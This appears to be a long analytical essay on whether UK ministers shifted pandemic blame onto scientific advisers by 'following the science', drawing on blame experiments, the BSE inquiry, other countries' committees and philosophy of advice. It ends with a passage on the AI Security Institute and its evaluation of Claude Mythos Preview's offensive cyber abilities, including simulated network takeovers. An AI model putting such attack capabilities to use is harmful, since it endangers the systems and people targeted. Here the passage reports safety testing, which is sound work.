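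The members were free to speak out because most of them had university posts, which did not depend on pleasing ministers. With only a video link and £40,000 in donations, a dozen volunteers could attract as much attention as a government committee. Journalists took the group seriously from its first day because of King's old job. Rutter, however, thought he should step aside as convenor because his quarrel with the government might overshadow the group's work.

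Journalists needed scientists to interview, but many of SAGE's were reluctant because the government had asked them not to reveal what the committee discussed. Pagel thought their silence partly explained her group's success with the media.

The group also relied on public data. It held its briefings on Fridays because the government usually released its weekly figures earlier that day, and it could criticise the modelling of school reopenings only because SAGE's papers were public. If the government had published nothing, King could still have complained about secrecy, but his scientists would have had much less to say about the virus. Outside experts on AI would face the same problem if the only people who could test a dangerous model worked for its developer or the government.

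## Does citing experts protect politicians from blame?

David King worried that ministers were setting scientists up to take the blame for the pandemic. This would protect ministers only if the public shifted blame to the scientists. Economists and political scientists have tested whether people shift blame in this way, though mostly in settings unrelated to science.

### Why politicians fear blame

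The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to losses, or the threat of them, than to gains. A government that closes one hospital and opens another of the same size will therefore lose more support than it gains. Weaver listed tactics for avoiding blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon.

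In March 2020 ministers could expect a lot of blame and little credit whether or not they imposed a lockdown. A lockdown would close businesses and schools, and without one, hospitals would fill up.

The political scientist Christopher Hood sorted ways of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies change how people see a failure, through excuses, spin or keeping a low profile. Agency strategies move formal responsibility to another body, such as a regulator or contractor. Policy strategies change what the government does so that it attracts less blame, for example by following a fixed rule instead of using judgement.

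"Following the science" was a presentational strategy that sounded like an agency strategy. It suggested that ministers had handed the decision to scientists, but ministers kept all their legal powers, and SAGE never had the authority to close a school. If ministers had followed a rule of doing whatever SAGE recommended, that would have been closer to a policy strategy, because they could have said they never made a choice of their own.

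Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) also distinguish blame avoidance before a failure from blame avoidance after it. Ministers used the slogan in the spring of 2020, before anyone knew how many people would die. Cummings blamed the experts in 2025, after the Inquiry had found fault.

A study by MacAulay and colleagues, summarised in Policy & Politics' *Just following the science* (2023), argues that ministers who say they are just following officials' advice abdicate their responsibility. According to another summary, by Transforming Society, politicians first cited scientific advice to make decisions look legitimate and later to deflect criticism. This is evidence of what politicians were trying to do, but it doesn't show whether their audience blamed them less.

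### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

The best-known experiment on this is in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012). Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine each to the first and second players and one each to the other two. The first player could also hand the choice to the second, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group. The researchers used the points taken to measure blame.

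| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player handed over the choice, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player left the choice to a die (tested with other groups) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to another player cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% of them handed over the choice when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when nobody could. Leaving the choice to a die gave less protection, so the receivers were looking for a person to blame.

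The effect persisted when other students played ten rounds with changing partners. Receivers continued to spare the first player, and the share of first players who handed over the decision rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Blame shifted even though the receivers knew exactly who had done what, which suggests that publishing advice is not enough to keep blame in the right place.

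Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair result. In the main version of the game, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split. Once the first player had handed over the choice the chance was 40%, because four in ten second players chose the unfair split. The second player's choice then raised it from 40% to 100%. Of the total rise of 61 percentage points, the first player caused 1 and the second player 60, so the first player should take less than 2% of the blame. The receivers were harsher than that, since about a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from the first. (The formula strictly uses what receivers expect other players to do, which may have differed from these figures.)

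A minister who receives advice and then decides is like the second player. The scientists may have made a lockdown more or less likely, but the minister makes it certain by signing the order. On this reasoning, taking advice should give a minister very little protection from blame. The minister gets the first player's lighter punishment only if people believe that the scientists made the decision, and ministers encouraged that belief by saying they were "following the science".

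People can also blame someone who had no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) reports a version of the game in which handing over the choice removed the fair option, so the intermediary could only pick between two unfair splits. Receivers still punished the intermediary more, and the original decision-maker less, than when the decision-maker chose an unfair split directly. The intermediary escaped this extra punishment only when they could do nothing but start a random draw. When scientists have to advise on a choice between bad options, people may therefore blame them for how bad the options are.

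Who announces a decision also affects blame, and here the results are less encouraging for politicians. In an experiment reported in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, one player decided how to divide money, and either that player or a spokesperson told the recipients. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the bad news. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. The comparison with Vallance and Whitty is loose, because they did more at Downing Street briefings than read out a decision, but a politician who sends an expert to announce something unpopular may make the public angrier with both of them.

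### Potholes in Normaltown

Laboratory games leave out most of what citizens know about politics, including who is supposed to be in charge. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) used a more realistic setting in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*. They asked 1,000 people, recruited online in England, to imagine living in "Normaltown" and showed them photographs of its badly damaged roads, which participants rated at about 9 out of 100. They then split participants into four groups of 250, told each group something different about who managed the repairs, and asked how much local politicians were to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

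| What participants read about road repairs | Average blame for politicians |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about who managed them | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed them day to day | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private company managed them | 77.9 |

Delegating to an internal unit reduced blame by about four points compared with politicians who ran the service themselves, but not below the level for politicians about whom participants had read nothing. Politicians therefore have more reason to avoid boasting that they run the roads than to blame the managers.

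Contracting out to a company did not reduce blame by a statistically significant amount. James and colleagues suggest that people blamed politicians for choosing a private firm. They call this "blame reversion", Hood's term for blame that returns to the person who tried to pass it on. However, the difference between the internal unit and the company was not statistically significant either, so the experiment cannot show that one reduces blame and the other does not. *A cross-cultural replication* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and extended it to Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 people in all, and did find support for the idea that contracting out reduces blame.

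The effect of delegation in these experiments ranges from about two thirds in the laboratory to about a twentieth in Normaltown. The Normaltown figure is probably the better guide to a government in trouble, because the participants were adults thinking about politicians and gave them at least 75 points of blame whatever they read. But no one in the Normaltown scenario was an expert, and people may more readily accept that a scientist settled a question than that a roads manager did.

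### Surveys during the pandemic

Several research teams ran survey experiments on scientific advice during the pandemic, but most measured support for a policy rather than blame. Someone might support a lockdown because scientists recommend it and still blame the Prime Minister a year later for imposing it too late.

The largest of the support studies, *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies Across Countries*, covered seven countries, including Britain. According to UC Santa Barbara, the researchers surveyed 13,000 people between August and November 2020. Each person judged one of two plans, a strict one to keep cases down or one that put economic recovery first. The researchers varied the plan's stated supporters: liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or non-partisan scientists. They found that plans backed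 by scientists or by both sides won wider support than plans backed by one side. This gives ministers a legitimate reason to mention their advisers, since a country in a pandemic needs people of all parties to follow the same rules.

Politicians may lose trust by appearing alongside their advisers, though. *Dangerous liaisons* (Farjam, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment conducted in May 2020 with 1,131 adults in Lombardy, one of the regions hit hardest by the first wave. According to an article about the study on the LSE Impact Blog, participants trusted both scientists and politicians more when the two appeared separately than when they appeared together. If the result holds elsewhere, the British prime minister and the two scientists flanking him each earned less trust than they could have separately. The experiment measured reactions to public health measures, not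 whom people blamed for them.

Three weeks before the 2020 American election, Acharya, Gerring and Reeves found that people were more likely to blame the government for letting the virus spread, but that support for the incumbent stayed the same (*Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*, 2021). Their earlier surveys in India, Britain and the United States had also suggested that voters were unlikely to reward or punish politicians for their handling of the pandemic. Politicians may therefore have less to fear from blame than Weaver's theory implies, at least when voters have already made up their minds.

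Scientists can attract blame too. Research described by the University of Illinois found that the more worried people were about the virus, the more willing they were to punish a scientist who had accidentally underestimated how severe the pandemic would be. So advisers who make an honest mistake are most exposed to blame when the public is most frightened, which is also when ministers cite them most.

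Blaming others may also hurt a politician. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in survey experiments that elected leaders who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because accepting blame made them look like better leaders. Bartling and Fischbacher's game could not show this effect because receivers could only take points away. A prime minister might persuade people that the scientists were at fault and still look weak for blaming them.

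A direct test would present people with a failed policy and vary whether the minister had cited scientific advice for it. None of these experiments did that, so the best evidence comes from governments that relied on experts and later faced an inquiry.

### Mad cow disease

British ministers had relied on scientists in this way thirty years before the pandemic. BSE, or "mad cow disease", appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, and the government asked a small group of scientists chaired by Richard Southwood whether it threatened people. In February 1989 the group reported that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

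For the next seven years ministers and officials repeated the reassurance and mostly dropped the warning. Michie and colleagues say that ministers told the public beef was "perfectly safe" because they thought the public was irrational and feared it would panic. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans.

The BSE inquiry chaired by Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It criticised the government for treating the Southwood report, a provisional opinion, as scientific proof, and for being so anxious to prevent alarm that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. It did not find that ministers had lied, because most of them had believed what they said. The inquiry also concluded that ministers should not normally ask a committee which option to choose when the decision involves weighing considerations outside the committee's expertise, and that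 departments need enough expertise of their own to understand and question the advice they receive.

Some of the blame reached the scientists. According to Michie and colleagues, the inquiry pointed to flaws in the modelling of the disease and to advisers who failed to understand how farming worked in practice. Citing the Southwood report kept the issue manageable while the advice looked right, but it did not protect ministers from blame. Once the advice turned out to be wrong, their own statements showed that they had overstated it.

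BSE also shows that confident appeals to science can damage public trust, regardless of who gets the blame. Michie and colleagues describe how people lost faith in the institutions that were supposed to protect them. A minister who has said that science has settled the matter cannot change course without admitting fault, as they could if they had said "we think the risk is small, but we may be wrong."

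### Committees outside England

Other governments also set up expert committees for COVID-19 or relied on existing health agencies. They differed in whether the public could read the advice, who announced decisions and who had the legal power to make them.

| | Was the advice public in 2020? | Who announced decisions? | Who had legal authority? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wales | The Chief Medical Officer's written advice, from May | The First Minister and other ministers | Welsh ministers |
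| Scotland | Summaries of the advisory group's meetings from the outset, full minutes from November | The First Minister, often with medical advisers | Scottish ministers |
| Italy | Not until the summer | The Prime Minister | The national government by decree, with regions gradually involved |
| Netherlands | Yes | The Prime Minister and the health minister | Ministers, at first through regional emergency orders |
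| Sweden | The Public Health Agency published its recommendations | Mostly the agency | The agency for recommendations, the government or parliament for most binding bans |
| Japan | The experts' statements, but only summaries of their meetings | The Prime Minister, while experts held their own press conferences | The Prime Minister for emergencies, governors for most requests to the public |

Wales came closest to letting the public compare advice with decisions soon after they were made. Frank Atherton, its Chief Medical Officer, regularly briefed the Cabinet from March 2020 and supported his briefings with written notes, which the Welsh Government began to publish that May, according to Hallett. He told the Inquiry that government policy did not constrain his guidance. If a Welsh minister had claimed that Atherton demanded something, readers could have checked the claim against the published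 notes.

Publishing expert advice did not keep it separate from politics in the Netherlands. Mark Rutte, the Prime Minister, said in March 2020 that "the answer to all questions starts with the knowledge and experience of experts". The Outbreak Management Team, a group of about forty medical specialists, gave advice that anyone could read. *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making* describes a chairman who made the members speak with one voice and ministers who pressed him to defend their plans, such as reopening primary schools. Some members softened their advice before ministers saw it because they considered how much restriction the public would accept. Readers of the published advice could not tell how much of it was already a political compromise.

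Italy's government explicitly cited its technical-scientific committee when it announced harsh measures in the first two waves. Five of the committee's twelve experts belonged to government bodies, and members rarely contradicted the government in public. Other scientists disputed the official position on television, and some of the public came to see the committee as an "appendix" of the government. Citing such a committee does little to protect politicians from blame, because people who see the experts as part of the government will not treat their advice as an independent reason for its decisions.

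The same comparison, which also covers Germany and Britain, finds that politicians in all four countries relied on scientists most heavily at the start. Later the scientists disagreed more, economic and social concerns grew, and the gap between advice and policy widened. Politicians could then "shop around" for advice that suited them. Ministers thus had the best chance of avoiding blame by citing experts in the first few months, when there were few rival opinions.

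Sweden went furthest in delegating decisions to experts. Its constitution limits ministers' power to direct agencies in individual cases, and the Public Health Agency, with the state epidemiologist Anders Tegnell as its public face, explained most of the strategy to the public. This is the real-world case most like the first player handing over the choice in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. The official Corona Commission, which gave its final report in February 2022, still faulted the government. It supported the decision to rely mainly on advice instead of compulsion, but concluded that the government had depended too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments and should have taken the lead itself.

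Japan's experience shows that experts can draw blame towards themselves when they explain what politicians have left unexplained. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe did not consult the expert panel his government had just set up before asking schools across the country to close in February 2020. The panel then began to publish its own views and explain them to the press, and became so prominent that it seemed to be running the response. The panel's own leaders objected in June 2020, saying publicly that they had given the impression of deciding policy and asking the government to define its role and theirs more clearly. The government replaced the panel with a new committee the following month.

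### What inquiries did with the blame

James and colleagues cite research which found that inquiries set up by ministers have, under some circumstances, shifted blame from the ministers to public agencies. In Britain, the direction of blame changed over time. In October 2021, nineteen months after the first lockdown, a report by two House of Commons committees placed a good part of the blame on advisers. It criticised "groupthink" and a "slow and gradualist" approach that ministers and scientists had shared. Michie and colleagues complain that the report made the ministers' main failing sound like not arguing with their scientists hard enough.

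Four years later, Hallett placed more of the blame on the governments. Her UK Covid-19 Inquiry praised SAGE for providing high-quality advice at extreme speed, and she criticised ministers for their slogan of "following the science". The scientists also received some blame, and rightly, because key advisers had admitted errors, as the BBC reported. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office, by then under a government of a different party, criticised those who had received the advice, listing among the failures of the time a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way".

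Public opinion seems to have moved less than the official reports did. Michie and colleagues (2022) cite surveys in which trust in scientists held up through the pandemic while trust in the government's decisions came under severe strain. If most people had accepted that the scientists were in charge, trust in both should have fallen. Trust is only a rough stand-in for blame, since people can trust scientists in general and still blame Chris Whitty. But together with the small effect in Normaltown, the surveys suggest that ministers' appeals to science shifted only a modest share of the blame among the public as a whole. A hostile minority did blame the advisers intensely, and the advisers suffered for it.

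The delay in assigning blame may have helped ministers more than shifting it to experts did. A politician who expects to leave office before an inquiry reports needs protection only until then. Hallett's report came out more than five years after the first lockdown and three years after Johnson had left office. Phillips reported more than three years after voters had removed the government that handled BSE. Prime Minister Stefan Löfven, who had relied on Sweden's Public Health Agency, resigned three months before the Corona Commission finished. Inquiries are slow for many reasons, however, and nobody has shown that citing experts makes them slower.

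## Where advice ends and decision begins

To divide blame fairly between ministers and scientists, an inquiry must know which of them made each choice. The official British position is that "science advisers advise and ministers decide", as Vallance told the Covid Inquiry. Whitty has described SAGE's relationship with ministers in much the same way.

The slogan goes back to Margaret Thatcher, who used it to answer the charge that her personal economic adviser, Alan Walters, had too much power. In October 1989 Neil Kinnock, the leader of the opposition, told her in Parliament that government policy would stay confused as long as she kept Walters. "Advisers advise and Ministers decide," she answered, according to a transcript from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Nigel Lawson, the Chancellor, soon resigned and blamed Walters's position in his letter.

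The Government Office for Science defines the adviser's role more strictly than Thatcher's slogan does. In its closing submissions to the Inquiry, it said that SAGE's role was not to make decisions "or to tell decision-makers what they should do". Under the slogan, an adviser may recommend a lockdown as long as a minister makes the final choice, but the Office's definition rules out even the recommendation.

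### The democratic argument

The case for leaving decisions to ministers rests on three premises:

- Decisions in an emergency trade some things that people value against others.
- Whoever makes those trade-offs should have to answer to the public for them.
- Citizens can vote ministers out of office, but not advisers.

If all three are true, ministers should make the trade-offs.

The arguments over schools and lockdowns make the trade-offs hard to deny. In *Following the Science*, Bradley and Roussos conclude that scientific advice alone cannot settle which policy to adopt.

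Experts may well know more about the virus, but they have no special knowledge of how much other people value schooling or the freedom to visit their parents. This weakens the objection that experts would make better choices, which someone might raise against the second premise.

Elections give voters little control over any single lockdown, because voters choose a government only every few years and on many issues at once. They have even less control over the Chief Medical Officer, whom they do not elect.

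The argument is good, but it shows only who should make the trade-offs. The official doctrine holds only if advisers can also do their job without making any important trade-offs themselves.

### Light and heavy advice

In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch examines how far SAGE kept to the doctrine. He calls advice "normatively light" if it does not endorse any option. Light advice might describe what would happen if the government closed schools, or the best way to reach a goal that ministers have chosen. "Normatively heavy" advice recommends an option, as in "close the schools now". Light advice still involves some value judgements, because someone has to choose which options to describe.

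Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller, told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE "does not recommend policy". Birch finds that this was mostly true until the end of February, with exceptions such as advice against screening travellers at ports, but was no longer true after that.

| Date in 2020 | What the advisers wrote | Type of advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Whether to start with strict measures or add them later was "a political decision" | Light |
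| 4 March | SAGE had "not provided a recommendation" on which measures to choose | Light |
| 5 March | "The science supports" isolating people with symptoms and their households, and later the vulnerable | Borderline |
| 10 March | Using only some of the available measures "would be ideal" | Heavy |
| 16 March | The modelling group agreed that a strategy including school closures "should be followed as soon as practical" | Heavy |
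| 18 March | The evidence "now supports" closing schools nationally | Heavy in effect |

On 10 March, SAGE recommended against the full set of measures. It feared that if the government suppressed the virus completely in the spring, a worse wave would follow in the autumn, when hospitals are busier. SAGE assumed that restrictions would last 13 to 17 weeks at most, and that no vaccine or treatment would arrive in time.

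Birch thinks the advice changed on 16 March mainly because a new option emerged. Ferguson's team modelled closing schools about two thirds of the time for the 18 months or more until there was a vaccine. They called suppression "the only viable strategy". That conclusion depended on both the model and the judgement that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than very long school closures. Birch calls the conclusion a "mixed judgement" because it needs both scientific facts and values.

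### When advisers may tell ministers what to do

Birch thinks that in normal times advisers should give light advice, which does not recommend a single option. If scientists recommend one option and ministers accept it, the only reason ministers can give the public for their decision is that they trusted their advisers. Scientists, whom voters cannot remove, have then weighed the needs of hospitals against those of schools, and the ministers have not. Birch calls this an "accountability gap".

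Birch would allow such a gap in some emergencies, by which he means situations where a significant fraction of a country's citizens could soon die and no plan exists for managing the risk. He borrows the idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break ordinary moral rules when their whole community is in immediate danger. In such an emergency, a clear instruction is more likely to get ministers to take a particular action than a complicated list of options, which they may misunderstand.

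An adviser's usual obligations give way, on his account, when all of these conditions hold:

- (a) The adviser has reached the justified conclusion that a specific action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
- (b) Giving political leaders a light presentation of several options, including that action, would not reliably lead them to take it.
- (c) The outcome would be so catastrophic for the whole of society that the need to bring about the action reliably overrides the adviser's other obligations, including the obligation to help keep decisions democratically accountable.

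Birch bases a rule for advisers on these conditions but makes it stricter. The adviser must justifiably believe that the action is the "only robust way" to avert the catastrophe, not merely the best one.

Birch's main example is the advice of 16 March. SAGE's planning scenario assumed the virus would infect 80% of the population and kill 1% of those infected, or about 520,000 people. Ferguson's team projected that even with milder measures, demand for intensive care would be at least eight times hospital capacity. Critics objected that the model's assumptions were too tentative to justify the recommendation. Birch answers that SAGE had expected a shortage of beds since February, and that news from Wuhan and Lombardy supported that expectation.

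The advice of early March is a harder case for Birch. SAGE recommended the more moderate strategy because it believed this would avert an even worse disaster in the autumn. Birch accepts that conditions (b) and (c) plausibly held then too. He rejects the recommendation only because SAGE had considered too few options to justify that belief.

Birch is right about the mistake, but the example shows that his conditions are a poor guide for an adviser in the middle of a crisis. Scientists who have overlooked an option do not know they have, so SAGE's members could have read his conditions on 10 March and concluded that they met all three. Heavy advice also did harm that lighter advice might have avoided, because SAGE had left ministers free to start with strict measures on 27 February but was advising against them two weeks later.

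The United States made a similar mistake in 1976, after swine flu killed a soldier at an army base. Pamuk's *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* describes how an expert committee recommended producing a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. But the head of the Centers for Disease Control, the national public health agency, wanted to immunise the whole population. He secured the members' agreement by telephone and sent a recommendation to President Ford, who accepted it. About 40 million people had the vaccine, which was linked to a rare nerve disease, and the pandemic never came. Several of the scientists later said they had thought a pandemic was unlikely.

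Condition (b) requires scientists to predict what politicians will do, and SAGE's modellers had already done this badly when they assumed that ministers would not accept a lockdown. The condition is also incomplete, because it requires that light advice would fail without requiring that heavy advice would work any better.

In the autumn of 2020, ministers adopted only one of the five measures on SAGE's September shortlist. Birch thinks SAGE should have recommended all five, so that the government would have had to adopt them or be seen to ignore its own scientists. But SAGE's advice was still secret, and Johnson rejected a circuit breaker even after scientists had recommended one to him in person. A firmer recommendation would probably have changed little unless the government had published it at once.

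Birch proposes a good safeguard against overconfident recommendations. Advisers who recommend an option should also describe the circumstances in which the government would seriously regret taking it. Under this rule, SAGE would have had to warn in early March that if a vaccine came sooner than expected, the moderate strategy would have led to tens of thousands of deaths that stricter measures could have prevented. A minister who read that might have asked how likely a vaccine was.

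### How much evidence is enough

Even advisers who give light advice, and so don't choose between policies, have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to say something. That decision depends partly on values, so light advice may be less safe than it looks.

Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is good enough. How good it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

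The philosopher Heather Douglas applied this argument to scientific advisers. In an example that Pamuk recounts, deaths from breathing problems rise when an air pollutant is present, but nobody is sure that the pollutant causes them. Advisers can emphasise either the danger or the uncertainty. Douglas argues that they have a moral duty to consider the consequences of being wrong, and that here they should emphasise the danger because missing a real threat would be worse than raising a false alarm.

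Suppose infections are doubling every four days, and advisers must decide when to warn ministers that, unless they act, hospitals will be overwhelmed. Businesses will close needlessly if the warning is wrong, but people will die for lack of treatment if the advisers stay silent and hospitals are overwhelmed.

Suppose that a false alarm does harm F, a missed warning does harm M, and the chance that hospitals will be overwhelmed is p. Counting only the harm from mistakes, the expected harm is p × M if the advisers stay silent and (1 − p) × F if they warn. Warning is therefore better when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a missed warning is four times as bad as a false alarm, the advisers should warn once the chance passes 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%.

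| New infections a day | Chance that hospitals will be overwhelmed (invented figures) | Advisers should start warning here if they think that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5% | a missed warning is 19 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20,000 | 20% | a missed warning is 4 times as bad |
| 30,000 | 50% | the two mistakes are equally bad |
| 40,000 | 80% | a false alarm is 4 times as bad |

Infections take eight days to grow from 10,000 to 40,000, so two advisers could agree on every number in the middle column and still give the warning eight days apart, if one acts at the lower figure and the other at the higher. The Covid Inquiry criticised a delay of about that length before the first lockdown. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities also have to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm.

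The obvious reply is that advisers should give ministers the middle column and let them decide when to act. The philosopher Gregor Betz makes the best defence of the official doctrine by arguing for a version of this, in which scientists report their uncertainty so carefully that they never have to choose which kind of error to risk.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a 20% chance has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 20%, and must have judged the evidence for it to be good enough. SAGE's planning assumptions of 4 March 2020 put R at 2.4 for a population taking no precautions. A study in the Lancet had estimated 2.7, and researchers at Los Alamos had estimated between 4.7 and 6.6. A modeller has to choose among these figures before calculating the chance that hospitals will be overwhelmed.

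Advisers can answer Rudner in part by reporting a range, which leaves more of the judgement to ministers. But every extra range makes the advice longer and harder to follow, and someone has to decide what to leave out. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's critics had a point, but argues that for practical reasons science advisers still have to make value judgements.

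Evans (2021) argues in *SAGE advice and political decision-making* that SAGE made one such judgement, about how much certainty to require before acting, without announcing it. He argues that both the scientists and the government demanded too much. The modellers had said in early February that accurate estimates would come only weeks after the virus was widespread. On 20 February SAGE still called it "essential" to understand how well surveillance worked before considering measures to slow the spread. On 5 March it saw "no scientific grounds" for moving beyond containment.

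Waiting for better data meant, in practice, treating early action as a worse mistake than late action, though it looked like ordinary scientific caution. By 13 March SAGE's reasoning had changed. The committee still found no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay household isolation, but now supported introducing it as soon as practically possible. Confirmed cases had risen from 51 to 797 in ten days. Evans blames ministers more than scientists, because ministers could have asked SAGE about the risks of each kind of error and did not.

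American advisers weighed the same kind of risk over face masks. If they overstated how well masks worked, the public might buy up supplies that hospitals needed. If they understated it, more people might catch the virus. Pamuk says they chose to understate it and told Americans not to buy masks, without mentioning the uncertainty or the trade-off. When they reversed the advice in April 2020, many people did not accept the new advice. Protecting hospital supplies was a reasonable aim, but people could not judge that aim if they thought they were hearing a plain fact about masks.

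### Boundary work

If advice always contains some value judgements, people have to choose where to draw the line between advice and decision. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this "boundary work", arguing that scientists and politicians build, negotiate and defend the boundary between them. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in government, argues that advisory bodies produce science and politics together, so neither is complete before the other begins.

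SAGE was doing boundary work, drawing a line between science and politics, when on 27 February it called the choice between early and gradual restrictions "a political decision". Birch points out that the choice also depended on an epidemiological question, how the virus would spread under each plan. By calling the choice political, SAGE did not have to answer that question. Ministers moved the line the other way when they said they were "following the science", which made their own choices look like SAGE's.

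Politics can also enter the science directly. In the summer of 2020 officials and modellers drew up a new reasonable worst-case scenario. It assumed that government measures would bring R down to about 1 in mid-September and hold it there until the end of October. The modelling group later described the scenario as "agreed with ministers". The measures ministers took in September were too weak to stop infections rising, and the epidemic soon became worse than the scenario had assumed.

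In a follow-up article, Birch distinguishes neutral advice, which avoids politically contested value judgements, from independent advice, which scientists produce without political influence. He thinks no advice can be completely neutral or independent. Governments can still limit political influence. Ministers can reasonably tell modellers which measures they would accept, but should not tell them how well those measures will work.

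Smallman, who worked for two departmental chief scientific advisers in the mid-2000s, thinks the idea of separating science from politics is "bogus". Her former colleagues tried splitting advice to ministers into separate papers on science and policy, so that the government could publish the first and keep the second confidential. They gave up after several months. The policy under discussion had shaped the questions and the choice of evidence, so anyone who read the science paper could work out the policy.

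This is good evidence that officials cannot easily keep a policy secret while publishing the science behind it. The UK government had the same difficulty with SAGE's minutes in 2020. But the trial does not show that readers could not have told a finding from a decision.

Smallman also wants to keep the distinction between advisers and politicians. She worries that people who insist on pure, independent science will disguise political issues as technical ones, which hands decisions to experts and shields politicians from scrutiny. If politicians chose the wrong option in the pandemic, she wants the public to blame them rather than the scientists.

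### A line drawn for accountability

A country needs a voting age so that everyone knows who can vote, even though people don't suddenly become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday. A line between advice and decision can be useful in the same way, because the public then knows who has to answer for a choice, even if scientists and ministers could have drawn the line somewhere else.

Evans defends a distinction between a technical phase of decision-making, in which people try to act by the standards of science, and a political phase, in which they try to act by the standards of democracy. Both phases involve values, and they can happen at the same time. But a modeller who ignores inconvenient data fails by a different standard from a minister who ignores the public.

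The line between advice and decision helps only if advisers state the value judgements in their advice. Rudner thought scientists become more objective by being precise about these judgements rather than pretending to make none. Pamuk doubts scientists always notice them. She suggests that committees publish written dissents, as judges on the US Supreme Court do, so that the public can see which assumptions the majority made. Ministers would then have to take responsibility for the side they follow. They might also pick whichever side suited them, and Pamuk admits there is little evidence about how they would behave.

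Ministers also have to give their own reasons. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, came close to doing so at a briefing on 23 April 2020, when she said that "the science will never be exact" and that her government would have to make careful judgements as well. Hallett quotes these remarks with approval. The UK government did so in June 2020, when it published its reasons for relaxing the two-metre rule.

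Politicians will often prefer to say less. Bradley and Roussos suspect that politicians claimed to be following scientific advice partly to avoid responsibility for decisions that might turn out badly. Advisers can make that responsibility harder to avoid by putting their assumptions in writing. In the hospital example, they could say that they were warning at 20,000 infections a day because they considered a missed warning four times as bad as a false alarm. A minister who thought the two mistakes equally bad could wait until 30,000, a little over two days later, but would have to explain why.

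## How AI safety institutes inform ministers, and how ministers have cited them

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce and said it had modelled the new team on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's COVID-19 vaccines. Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, which had signed contracts with drug companies, the AI team came to produce mainly advice. In November 2023 the AI team became the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

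AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, nor can it block a release or impose a penalty, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers* (2026), from the website AI Democratic Governance. Drawing on AISI's early account of its approach to testing, the trade association techUK (2024) likewise reported that AISI is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release their systems. AISI offered its tests as early warnings of possible harm and did not want them read as certifying a system as "safe" or "unsafe".

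Until the summer of 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July, broke up that department and transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The transfer brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister and put it in the department whose approval Vallance had needed to publish SAGE's minutes.

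### From the company to the minister

The easiest AISI finding to trace is the one on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access to the model. AISI decides which models it would like to test by estimating how much harm they could do to national security and society, but developers can refuse access.

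The AI Security Institute (AISI) then ran two kinds of test, which it summarised in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

Because each challenge tests one skill and a real attack combines many, AISI had built simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a company's systems, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on the technology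 that runs industrial machinery. However, it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack the machinery.

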